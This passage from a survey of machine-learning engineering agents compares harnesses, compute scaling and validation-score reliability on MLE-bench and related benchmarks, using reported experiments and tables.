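The first condition is the Chat harness described earlier. The backbone receives only a summary of the data and must return the whole corrected script after each failure. The attempt ends with the first valid submission.

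The other condition, Oneshot, gives the same backbone a coding agent's tools, so it can train a small version of its model before starting a full run. It gets only one successful full run, so, like Chat, it can't keep improving a finished solution.

Brilliantov and colleagues ran both conditions on 29 MLE-bench tasks with backbones of varying strength. They found that the tools made a dramatic difference for the two strongest, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and also helped Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model. They call this by far the largest effect in their study. They show the Chat scores only as points on a graph, so the exact size of the gap is not published. They give Oneshot figures for two backbones. GLM 5.2 won medals in 36.8% of attempts, with an average percentile rank of 55.2, and a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro won medals in 20.3%, with an average rank of 39.6.

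A Chat attempt can end within minutes, which would give Oneshot an unfair time advantage. The researchers therefore also filled six hours with independent attempts of each kind and submitted the one with the best validation score. They did not match the number of tokens.

The comparison measures the combined benefit of everything a shell adds, including a closer look at the data, quick tests of single ideas and small repairs that don't require rewriting the whole script. The experiment didn't test these separately, so it can't show which mattered most. It also can't show the total benefit of execution feedback, because Chat already receives error traces.

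The benefit also depends on the backbone's training. The preview versions of the DeepSeek V4 models scored about the same with and without the tools, while the final versions did clearly better with them. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, the final versions had similar base models but much more training as coding agents. They suggest that how much a backbone gains from a shell depends more on this training than on the model's size. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one family of models, and the final versions may differ from the previews in other ways.

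### Repairing crashes and choosing better methods

Running code can help an agent fix a broken program and find out which of two working programs is better. An agent that ran code only to fix bugs would submit a working version of its original idea.

Repairing code matters a great deal because so many programs fail. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 61% of the programs it tried were faulty. The conference summary of *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* also attributes most of the benefit of repeated rounds to recovery from buggy first drafts. The paper's scores are consistent with this, since the first two revisions gave 19.7 of the 33.7 points gained on MLE-bench. But these early gains could also have come from better methods, if the agent tried its most promising ideas first.

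Repeated debugging helps only up to a point. *AutoKaggle* (2024), which presents an early multi-agent system for Kaggle competitions, varied the number of debugging attempts and found that performance levelled off at 10 to 15, presumably because the system couldn't fix the remaining bugs with more attempts of the same kind.

*OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the second benefit by measuring whether agents learn from the results of their earlier attempts. The benchmark has 20 machine learning tasks from Kaggle and ten combinatorial problems, such as finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The agent starts with a working but suboptimal solution and has up to 20 steps to improve it. In one condition it sees its earlier solutions with their scores and errors, and in the other it does not. The harness runs and scores the attempts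 in both conditions, so the experiment tests the effect of seeing past results, not the effect of running code.

The table covers ten of the 19 models tested. For each, it shows the number of tasks on which the agent did better after 20 steps with the history than without it.

| Model | Machine learning (of 20) | Combinatorial (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 4 |
| Grok-3 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 4 |
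| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 13 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Thinking | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6 | 8 |

On the machine learning tasks, the history helped most of the stronger models and seemed to hurt the two weakest, which did worse the more steps they took. Many of the individual results are weak evidence, because a model that gained nothing from the history would still do better with it on at least 14 of 20 tasks about 6% of the time. The overall pattern is more convincing, since all ten leading models from 2024 and 2025 that Li and colleagues tested did better with the history on more than half of the machine learning tasks.

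On the combinatorial problems, those ten models won only 56 of 100 comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that a validation score tells a model which direction to go in, while a message such as "node visited twice" identifies a fault without showing how to reorganise the route. Models often discarded a nearly correct route and started again, where a person would have repaired the broken link. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, was an exception. Its invalid answers fell from 58% without the history to 38% with it, so it benefited mainly from learning to avoid errors. (The models wrote these answers directly, without writing a program to search for them.)

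A smaller experiment comes closest to separating the two benefits. Li and colleagues had three models write their machine learning solutions from scratch, again with and without the history. After 20 steps, 15% of GPT-4o's solutions were faulty in both conditions, but it did better with the history on 11 tasks and worse on four. Grok-3's results were identical to GPT-4o's. Since the history didn't make either model's programs more reliable, the improvement probably came from better choices of method. Qwen2.5-72B gained almost nothing from the history, doing better on eight tasks and worse on seven.

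Brilliantov and colleagues published transcripts that include examples of such choices. In one competition, the agent has to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails, or report that a whale is new. GLM 5.2 chose a two-stage program early on. The first stage turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the second finds the most similar known whales. The agent then calculated that its validation score would rise from 0.663 to 0.722 if it recognised every new whale correctly, but it decided to improve the first stage before working on that problem. All of its later changes, recorded at 63 points in the run, were adjustments to the same program, such as using larger images or a different threshold for calling a whale new.

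In another competition, where the task is to find the words that express a tweet's sentiment, the same backbone used its model's predictions on unlabelled tweets as extra training data. A second round raised the validation score from 0.7199 to 0.7212. The agent checked the five parts of its cross-validation separately, found that four had improved and one had got slightly worse, and registered the new version. An error trace could not have guided either decision, because both programs already worked. The gain of 0.0013 may not carry over to the test data.

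There is strong evidence that running code helps agents fix errors, because a program that never runs gets no credit. The evidence that it also helps them find better methods is more indirect, and suggests that only fairly capable models benefit much in this way. No experiment here measures the two benefits directly by giving an agent its error traces but hiding its scores.

### Choosing the next solution to improve

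Once an agent has a shell, a harness can still try to direct its work over a longer period. Brilliantov and colleagues tested this by running a series of Oneshot sessions for 24 hours with GLM 5.2. They compared four rules for what each new session starts from:

- Chain continues from the most recent solution.
- Greedy continues from the one with the best validation score.
- UCB1 balances good scores against solutions that the agent has revised less often.
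- Best-of-N starts every session from nothing.

UCB1 gives each solution $n$ the value

$$R(n)=\frac{\text{rank}(n)}{V-1}+0.75\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V+1)}{C(n)+1}},$$

where $V$ is the number of solutions so far and $C(n)$ is the number of direct revisions of solution $n$. The rank runs from 0 for the worst to $V-1$ for the best, and a solution gets credit for the best score among its descendants. Suppose there are five solutions. The best has three revisions and gets a value of $1+0.50=1.50$. The second best has none and gets $0.75+1.00=1.75$, so the next session works on that one. Using ranks instead of raw scores lets the same formula work for every metric.

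The four rules performed about equally well. Their average percentile ranks were 64.7 for Chain, 66.2 for Greedy, 66.9 for UCB1 and 64.2 for Best-of-N, and no difference between any two was statistically significant. Even Best-of-N, whose sessions get no information from earlier ones, was only 2.7 points behind UCB1 (95% interval from 6.6 behind to 1.4 ahead). Toledo and colleagues had also found that the search policy mattered little, though in their harnesses the backbone could not run commands itself.

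### One long session

Brilliantov and colleagues then removed the search rule. Their agent, Malena, works in a single session for the full 24 hours, can make any number of submissions and chooses what to try next. The harness provides a register of submissions, a tool that shows the remaining time and hardware use, and a way to run jobs in the background.

The table shows Malena's lead over Best-of-N after 24 hours with each of five backbones. A negative number means Best-of-N did better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

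| Backbone | Medal rate | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +10.5* | +4.5* |
| GLM 5.2 | +12.0* | +5.5* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +12.8* | +9.4* |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +7.9* | −4.0* |

With the three strongest backbones, one long session was clearly better than several independent ones. This is only partly because the agent finds better methods when it can build on a full day of results. In the main experiment with GLM 5.2, Malena and Best-of-N had nearly the same average percentile under oracle selection (71.2 and 71.0), so their best solutions were about equally good. Malena's advantage in percentile came from choosing its final submission better.

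Small changes to the tools had surprisingly large effects. Malena did about as well without the background jobs, but when the researchers also removed the tool showing time and hardware use, its medal rate was 8.9 points below that of the standard version. Adding automatic messages about the elapsed time lowered the rate by 10.6 points. Information about running time therefore seems to help when the agent can request it but hurt when it is sent automatically. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the unexpected messages distracted the agent.

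A long session could also fill the model's context window. To test the effect of this, the researchers limited GLM 5.2 to 64,000 tokens, instead of its usual million, on ten difficult tasks. The agent had to replace its history with a summary an average of 9.5 times per run. It had a medal rate of 50.0%, compared with 57.5% for the unrestricted version, but with 40 runs of each, the difference could be due to chance.

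### Several agents at once

Adding more agents had no clear effect on Malena's medal rate. On the 14 harder tasks from the earlier comparison, the rate was 55.7% when Malena worked alone, 45.2% when the researchers encouraged it to delegate work to subagents, and 52.4% when three independent copies ran side by side. Neither difference from working alone was significant, and in a separate 12-hour experiment delegation raised the medal rate by four points.

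Only the group of three agents that could exchange messages did significantly worse. In every version with three copies, the agents shared one graphics processor, which may have slowed their experiments.

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* reports a similar result for a team with fixed roles, in which one agent explored the data, another wrote the code and a third checked it. The team scored 8.3 points lower on MLE-bench than a single agent, and the gap was about nine points when both had only three or five rounds. The researchers blame the overhead of coordination. These experiments cover only a few simple ways of organising a team, so they don't rule out a better one.

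### Malena against published harnesses

Testing one component at a time could miss benefits that appear only when a whole system works together. Brilliantov and colleagues therefore compared Malena with four complete harnesses, on 30 MLE-bench tasks for 24 hours with the same hardware:

- MLEvolve, the tree search with a searchable memory described above, asks the backbone for a complete program at each step.
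- AiScientist gives one main agent a set of specialised tools and subagents, and keeps its notes in shared files.
- Arbor has a coordinator that maintains a tree of ideas and agents that test each idea in a separate copy of the code.
- ScienceFlow manages one or more agents that explore the task in parallel.

Each cell gives the medal rate, followed by the average percentile rank.

| Backbone | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
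|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% / 72.8 | 60.0% / 68.5 | 52.2% / 64.2 | 50.0% / 63.9 | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% / 69.7 | 45.8% / 59.3 | 47.1% / 61.4 | 39.2% / 54.3 | 24.4% / 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% / 58.5 | 50.0% / 61.2 | 45.6% / 59.1 | 26.7% / 42.5 | 34.4% / 50.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% / 32.4 | – | 20.0% / 33.0 | 22.2% / 42.9 | – |

Malena's clearest win was with GLM 5.2, where it led AiScientist, the next-best harness, by 15.4 points (95% interval 8.7 to 21.9). With Kimi K3, it tied with Arbor on medals and was 4.3 percentile points ahead. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor and AiScientist averaged slightly better than Malena, but the differences were not significant.

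When both used the same backbone and had the same amount of time, the coding agent Malena had a higher medal rate than the search harness MLEvolve with each of the three stronger backbones. The differences ranged from 10 to 23 percentage points, and all three were significant. Part of the gap came from MLEvolve's choice of submission. With Kimi K3 and oracle selection, its medal rate was 63.3%, close to Malena's 65.6%.

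On 40 tasks from NatureBench, with eight hours per task, the results were similar. With GLM 5.2, Malena surpassed the published result on 21.7% of tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%, respectively. These figures count the best solution from the whole run, so a harness that submits more often has an advantage. MLEvolve submitted solutions for scoring about half as often as the other two.

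### The case for elaborate harnesses

Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that putting effort into elaborate harnesses gains little when the backbone is strong. Their results show that a weaker backbone can benefit more. With Gemma 4 31B, the search harness MLEvolve ranked 10.5 percentile points above Malena (95% interval 6.4 to 14.7), although its lead in medals was not significant. A small model may have trouble keeping track of its work in a long session, and a search harness does this for it. This explanation fits the results from OPT-BENCH, where the weakest models made poor use of their own history.

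Even an agent with a strong language model can benefit from extra support in short sessions. Brilliantov and colleagues gave Oneshot with GLM 5.2 several additions, including subagents, a search tool for pretrained models and guidelines for validation. Its medal rate rose significantly, from 36.8% to 41.8%.

Elaborate harnesses can also use far fewer tokens. With GLM 5.2, AiScientist's language-model bill was about a sixth of Malena's, because Malena resends its growing history at every turn. The graphics processor costs more than either language-model bill.

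The comparison may have favoured Malena, since the same researchers designed both. They tried to limit any bias by repairing faults in the other harnesses and testing alternative settings. In one test on ten tasks, MLEvolve used DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum reasoning effort, tried an average of 18.5 programs per run and won no medals. At medium effort it tried 62.8 programs, about as many of them faulty, and won medals in 25.0% of attempts. The researchers used medium effort for DeepSeek V4 Flash but kept the maximum for the other models, for which they report no similar test.

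Their experiments could also easily have missed moderate improvements, because each 24-hour condition had only three or four runs per task. UCB1 and Greedy, for example, had the same medal rate, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.7 to +5.7 points. That range includes a difference as large as the 5.7 points that Toledo and colleagues' new operators added to the medal rate of greedy search.

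*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for a harness that alternates between a coding-agent session that proposes ideas and up to three parallel sessions that carry them out. With GLM-5.1, it won medals in six of seven competitions from MLE-bench Lite, while the best earlier systems had won five. The one-competition difference comes from a single run, compared with published scores from systems that used other models. The agents could also search the web for existing solutions and see scores from a hidden evaluator while they worked, so the result is only weak evidence for the value of the harness alone.

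Evidence from other kinds of computer work suggests that the choice of harness still matters. *How good is your harness?* uses a statistical model to separate the effects of harness and backbone on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Picking the best harness improved results about as much as picking the best backbone, and some harnesses suited some backbones better than others. This is compatible with Malena's results, because a simple harness can be the best one. With GLM 5.2, the medal rate ranged from 24.4% to 62.5% depending on the harness, almost as large a difference as replacing GLM 5.2 with Gemma 4 31B made in Malena.

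## Do more hours, attempts and hardware keep helping?

More time, attempts and hardware usually improve an agent's results, but the gains shrink as the budget grows, and on some tasks the results hardly improve.

### The experiments of 2024

Chan and colleagues tested AIDE with more hours, attempts and hardware, and extra attempts made the biggest difference. o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview with one. These are pass@k figures, so achieving them in practice requires someone to pick out the winning attempt.

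Extra time helped less. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24 and a limit of 5,000 programs instead of 500. The researchers saved AIDE's best solution every hour and graded it afterwards. AIDE earned many of its medals in the first couple of hours and the rest more slowly.

The number of medals sometimes fell during a run because AIDE chooses its best program by validation score. Suppose that after ten hours its best program scores 0.84 on validation and would narrowly earn a bronze medal on the test data. An hour later, AIDE writes a program that scores 0.85 on validation but slightly worse on the test data. AIDE switches to the new program and loses the medal. With oracle selection, the count could never fall, because the program with the best test score would stay selected.

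Changing the hardware had no clear effect. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no graphics processor, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The standard errors were 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. In the logs that Chan and colleagues read, GPT-4o never tried to use the second processor. The experiment therefore shows that this agent made little use of its hardware, and a more capable one might gain much more from it.

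### Quality over a day

By 2026, agents were much better, but they still made most of their progress early in a run. Brilliantov and colleagues tracked four harnesses with GLM 5.2 for 24 hours on 30 MLE-bench tasks, using oracle selection. The average percentile rank rose quickly in the first few hours and levelled off after about five to ten. Most later gains were sudden jumps, when an agent submitted a new best solution. The curves for Kimi K3 had a similar shape.

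The harnesses improved at different rates. With GLM 5.2, AiScientist trailed the others for most of the day and caught up quickly in about the last four hours. A 12-hour test would therefore have made it look worse.

An agent's score six hours into a 24-hour run is a poor estimate of what it would achieve with a six-hour limit. Brilliantov and colleagues gave a stripped-down version of Malena several time limits, with almost identical prompts. Longer limits led to better final results, but runs with different limits already differed after the same number of hours, so the agent seems to plan around its deadline.

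The next table shows how GLM 5.2's average percentile rank on 29 tasks changes with the time available to Best-of-N, which runs independent Oneshot sessions. A single session has only one submission, so there is nothing to select.

| Time | Self-selection | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.2 | – |
| 12 hours | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| 24 hours | 64.2 | 71.0 |

Doubling the time from 12 to 24 hours improved the best solution by 3.0 points but the submitted one by only 1.6. The 95% intervals for the submitted solutions overlap widely, so the 1.6-point gain is uncertain.

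Parallel attempts had the same problem. In a 12-hour experiment on 14 harder tasks, running three copies of Malena instead of one raised the oracle percentile from 63.2 to 70.4, but the self-selected percentile only from 58.8 to 59.8. The extra copies found better solutions, but selecting by validation score often missed them.

### AIRA2's parallel workers

Many harnesses wait for each training run to finish before trying the next program. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that, on tasks that need a lot of computation, an agent working this way can test only about 1 to 20 programs a day, which is very few for a search through possible solutions.

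The agent AIRA2 has eight workers, each a coding agent with its own graphics processor, so it can run about eight times as many experiments in the same time. A central program stores every finished solution with its score. As soon as a worker is free, the central program gives it a solution to improve or, 15% of the time, two to combine. No worker has to wait for the others, which is useful because one worker's code can run for up to nine hours.

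The central program picks solutions at random but strongly favours the best ones. If there are $N$ solutions, the one with rank $r$ (1 is the best) has the probability

$$p(r)=\frac{(N-r+1)^5}{1^5+2^5+\dots+N^5}.$$

With ten solutions, the best has a 45% chance, the second 27% and the third 15%. Several workers can start from the same solution and develop it differently.

The table shows AIRA2's average percentile rank on 30 MLE-bench tasks. In the last row, the workers start every solution from scratch and don't see each other's work.

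| Processors | Backbone | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 1 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 8, no sharing | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

In the last 48 hours, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 1.6 percentile points, but the share of its attempts that earned gold rose from 41.1% to 52.2%.

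Going from one processor to four helped a great deal, but going from four to eight made almost no difference after the first few hours. Using eight workers that shared no results mainly saved time, since they levelled off after about nine hours, close to the score that a single worker reached in three days by building on its own solutions.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that search rules such as UCB1 did not significantly outperform independent sessions. But those sessions used one processor for 24 hours, while AIRA2's eight workers use 192 processor-hours in a day. Sharing may matter only once independent attempts have stopped improving. The two experiments also used different backbones and harnesses, so this explanation is only a guess.

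Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared set-ups with the same total computation. Using eight processors for three hours gave results 3.1 points better than using one for 24 hours, and the gap grew to 7.5 points when both set-ups had 144 processor-hours. The researchers suggest that parallel workers explore a wider range of solutions and are less likely to get stuck on one approach.

AIRA2's lead over other agents is partly due to its extra hardware, since the others had only one or two graphics processors. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIRA2 scored 71.7 after three hours on eight processors, about the same as CobraAgent's 72.7 after 24 hours on one.

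With only one processor, AIRA2 scored 56.8 after 24 hours, well behind the best agents that also used Gemini 3.0 Pro, FM-Agent 2.0 (69.6) and MLEvolve (64.1). AIRA2 is handicapped by training on only 80% of the labelled data, because its evaluation protocol reserves the rest. Still, its first place in the comparison depends heavily on the additional hardware.

### Predicting the benefit of more computation

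AIRA2's results with Gemini 3.0 Pro follow a fairly simple formula. For $N$ workers and $t$ hours, the predicted percentile rank is

$$P=100\cdot\frac{g}{g+1},\qquad g=0.973\,\log_{10}(2.631t+1)\,\log_{10}(4.854N+1).$$

For one worker and 24 hours, $g$ is about 1.35, the predicted score is 57, and the actual score was 56.8. For eight workers and 72 hours, the predicted score is 78 and the actual score was 76.0.

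The formula can also help divide a fixed budget between workers and hours. For $C$ processor-hours, the best number of workers is approximately

$$N^*=\sqrt{\frac{2.631\,C}{4.854}}.$$

With 24 processor-hours, this gives 3.6 workers, which rounds to four workers running for six hours each. The formula predicts a percentile of 61 for that choice and 57 for one worker running for 24 hours. With four times the budget, both the number of workers and the running time should double.

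To test the formula on another backbone, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the constant 4.854, which describes the benefit of adding workers, and refitted the other two constants to results from Gemini 3.1 Pro with one and two workers. The refitted formula predicted the eight-worker results with a typical error of 3.6 points. This is useful for planning, but too imprecise to show whether a small extension is worthwhile.

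The formula also assumes that unlimited time or workers would bring the agent to the 100th percentile. The results for individual tasks make this doubtful. These are AIRA2's average percentile ranks with Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight processors:

| Task | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying apple-leaf diseases | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Rating the appeal of pet photos | 54.4 | 63.4 | 88.6 |
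| Predicting magnetic interactions between atoms | 30.7 | 63.1 | 78.1 |
| Reading chemical structures from images | 19.7 | 57.7 | 69.1 |
| Predicting New York taxi fares | 37.5 | 38.8 | 37.0 |
| Predicting H&M customers' purchases | 27.6 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| Detecting toxic comments without bias | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.4 |

The average levels off partly because some tasks have no room for improvement and others are stuck at a low score. On the taxi, H&M and toxic-comments tasks, three days on eight processors achieved practically nothing more than three hours had. The agent presumably lacks a good enough approach to these tasks, and it does not find one through more runs of the same kind.

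AIRA2's work on the magnetic interactions task shows what a longer run can add. The agent gave its model a second quantity to predict during training, and the validation score got worse. A greedy search would have dropped the idea. But the agent saw in the log that training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the error was still falling. It concluded that it had stopped too soon, trained a larger model for longer and reached bronze level. It later reached silver and then gold by combining this solution with a faster way of preparing the data, taken from a much weaker program.

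### Condensing the record of a long run

The longer a run lasts, the more its record fills the backbone's context window and hides the useful parts among the details. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, describe how ML-Master 2.0 condenses this record as it works. The agent keeps information at three levels:

- Experience is the raw record of the current work, including code, error traces and scores.
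- Knowledge consists of short summaries of finished work, such as which features were harmful.
- Wisdom is general advice from other competitions, such as which models suit a certain kind of image.

ML-Master 2.0 first retrieves lessons from competitions with similar descriptions and gets a first program to run. It then writes a research plan with several directions and tests the plan's suggestions in parallel. When the tests are finished, a language model summarises the results, and the agent removes the raw record of the tests from its context before writing the next plan. On one task, this kept the context to about 70,000 tokens, while the full record would have exceeded 200,000.

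The agent won medals in 56.4% of attempts on the full MLE-bench, using DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale for 24 hours on two RTX 4090 graphics cards. To see which levels mattered, Zhu and colleagues removed them one at a time on MLE-bench Lite:

| Version | Valid submissions | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.5% | 72.7% |
| No knowledge | 95.5% | 59.1% |
| No wisdom | 95.5% | 54.5% |
| No experience | 54.5% | 22.7% |

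Removing experience hurt performance by far the most, but that version also had no results to summarise and could not revise its code after running it. The comparison therefore tests the effect of losing execution feedback more than the effect of losing memory.

The version without knowledge is the most relevant to long runs, because it kept everything in its raw form. It won medals in 13 of the 22 competitions, compared with 16 for the complete agent, but each version was run only once, so the difference could be luck. The wisdom came from 407 Kaggle competitions outside MLE-bench, and the agent had it before the run began, so its benefit doesn't show that condensing a long run helps.

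### What the runs cost

A standard MLE-bench evaluation runs each of the 75 tasks with three seeds, for a total of 225 runs of 24 hours, or 5,400 processor-hours. The table combines the cost estimates of Brilliantov and colleagues for two harnesses with GLM 5.2. The last row assumes that a run would cost the same on all 75 tasks as on the 30 they used.

| | Malena | AiScientist |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, per run | $12.12 | $1.95 |
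| One A100 for 24 hours | $24–85 | $24–85 |
| Total per run | $36–97 | $26–87 |
| Total for 225 runs | $8,100–21,900 | $5,800–19,600 |

AiScientist's language-model bill is much lower, but this reduces the total cost by only 10–28%. A shorter time limit would save more money than a harness that uses fewer tokens.

The language-model costs are estimates based on market prices from around September 2026, since the researchers ran the models on their own hardware. They priced the text that Malena resends at every turn at a tenth of the normal input rate. The cost ranking also depends on the backbone model. Kimi K3's price for output text is about 4.5 times GLM 5.2's, and MLEvolve's search generates so much text that it was the most expensive of the four harnesses tested with Kimi K3.

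Because of these costs, Brilliantov and colleagues ran each task only three or four times in their 24-hour experiments, compared with six to ten times in the shorter ones. The results of the long runs are therefore the least certain.

AIRA2's longest experiments used even more processor time. A 72-hour attempt on eight processors takes 576 processor-hours, and three attempts at each of 30 tasks take 51,840, almost ten times as many as a standard evaluation of the full benchmark. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIRA2 gained an average of 1.6 percentile points in the last 48 hours of each attempt, which took 384 processor-hours. At A100 prices, those processor-hours would cost about $380 to $1,360 per attempt, and an H200 usually costs more.

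## When does the validation score mislead the agent?

An agent uses validation scores to decide which program to improve during the search and which to submit at the end. A misleading score can lead it to spend hours on a poor program or submit the wrong one.

The validation–test gap is the difference between a program's validation score and its hidden test score. It does no harm if it is the same for every program. If the test rows are harder and every program loses 0.02, the program with the best validation score still has the best test score. But if some programs lose much more than others, the ranking can change. The selection gap measures the resulting loss as the difference in test score between the agent's best program and the one it submitted.

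### Luck, faulty scores and overfitting

Validation scores are noisy, so the best of many scores is usually higher than that program's true accuracy. Suppose an agent writes 20 programs for the Titanic task, each with a true accuracy of 0.80. With 179 validation passengers, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.03, and the highest of 20 independent measurements averages about 0.86. The program with the highest score would still get about 0.80 on the test.

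Noise also makes it hard to recognise a program that really is better. If one of the 20 has a true accuracy of 0.82, it gets the highest score only about 15% of the time. With 5,000 validation rows, it would do so about 93% of the time. These figures assume independent scores, but the scores of programs tested on the same rows are partly correlated, so the real effect of noise is smaller.

A bug can do more damage than bad luck. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether the person called it a tie. The metric is log loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and about 1.10 for giving all three outcomes equal probability. The agent's program stored the true outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function returned a perfect 0.0 for any predictions instead of crashing.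 A greedy search would keep this program as its best for the rest of the run, because no other program could score better.

Leaks inflate validation scores too. For example, an agent might add a column to the Titanic table with the average survival rate of everyone on the same ticket. For a passenger who shares a ticket with nobody, that average is the passenger's own label. The validation score will be excellent, but the column will be useless for predicting whether new passengers survived. The program that forecast Estonian electricity use had a similar fault, because it relied on figures that were missing at test time.

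An agent overfits to the validation data when it uses earlier scores to build a program that fits those particular cases. Suppose a task has 200 validation cases, half "yes" and half "no", and an agent makes 100 sets of predictions by tossing coins. The best set will be right on about 59% of the cases by luck. But if the agent reverses every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100, the vote will be right on about 71%. On new cases, it will still be right only half the time. With 5,000 validation cases, the same method would reach only about 54% on the validation data.

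### How much the errors cost

Toledo and colleagues replaced validation scores with test scores on MLE-bench Lite to measure how much relying on validation scores hurts agents' results. When they used test scores only to choose the final submission, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent.

They then let the test scores guide the search as well. Compared with the normal procedure, the total gain was 9.4 points for Monte Carlo tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15 for greedy search with the new operators and 16.6 for AIDE. For the tree-search and evolutionary agents, the whole gain came from choosing a better final program, so these agents had found good programs but failed to submit them. For the greedy agents, more than 60% of the gain came from that choice. The rest came from better guidance during the search, presumably because a wrong top score does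 more harm to a greedy search.

These gains overstate what a better selection method could achieve. Test scores are also noisy, so oracle selection partly picks programs that scored well by chance on the test rows. No method without access to the test labels could reliably find those programs.

Submitting several programs can reduce the loss. Toledo and colleagues found that counting the best of the three programs with the highest validation scores improved performance by about 10%. This doesn't help on MLE-bench, which grades one submission per attempt.

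Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of programs that agents had written for the same MLE-bench task. The program with the better validation score also had the better test score in 72.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random guess. They attribute the mismatches to overfitting and to differences between the validation and test data. If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution, 72.2% would correspond to a correlation of 0.64. Then, roughly, choosing the program with the best validation score would achieve about 64% of the improvement over an average program that choosing the one with the best test score would. The researchers left out pairs that were too close to call, so validation scores are probably less reliable for choosing among an agent's few best programs.

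The selection gap depends on how the agent works. Brilliantov and colleagues measured it for GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench tasks, with 24 hours per run. The table shows average percentile ranks.

| Strategy | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session (Malena) | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
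| Independent sessions (Best-of-N) | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the gap depends on whether the scores are comparable. A single long session usually scores its programs on the same validation rows with the same code, so their scores can be compared directly. Independent sessions each design their own validation, so one might hold out easy rows and report 0.84 while another holds out hard rows and reports 0.82 for a better program.

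They tested three remedies for independent sessions, with 12 hours per run:

| Version | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation guidelines in the prompt | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| All sessions start from one simple program and its validation split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| The harness holds back a fixed validation set with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

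Starting from a shared program produced the smallest selection gap but did not improve the submissions. It narrowed the gap by making the best programs worse, perhaps because the sessions explored less widely. A small gap is therefore not necessarily a good result, since an agent that writes only one program has a gap of zero.

A gap of 4.5 points remained even with the fixed validation set, which should have put every session's score on the same scale. This counts against the idea that incomparable splits are the main problem. The evidence is weak either way, because the 95% intervals overlap, at 2.4 to 5.9 points for this gap and 3.7 to 7.4 for the unchanged version.

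### AIRA2's hidden evaluation

AIRA2, the agent with eight parallel workers, does not let its workers compute their own validation scores. Its evaluation works as follows:

1. Before the run, the researchers divide the labelled data at random. They assign 80% to training, 10% to the search and 10% to the final choice. Every program in every run uses the same division.
2. The workers get the labels for the training data only.
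3. When a worker finishes a program, the harness runs it in a separate container and scores its predictions on the search data. The worker sees the score but not the labels.
4. The harness uses these scores to decide which programs the workers develop next.
5. At the end, the harness submits the program with the best score on the final-choice data, which played no part in the search.

A program that was lucky on the search data gets no advantage from that luck on the final-choice data. Luck can still affect the final choice, because the harness picks the best of many noisy scores, but the errors can't build up during the search.

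Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this protocol by removing it, so that each agent used its own validation splits and reported its own scores, as in AIDE. In a separate test, they kept the protocol but replaced the workers' coding agents with operators that return a complete program in a single reply. The table shows average percentile ranks on 30 MLE-bench tasks with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
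|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AIRA2 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Single-reply operators | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

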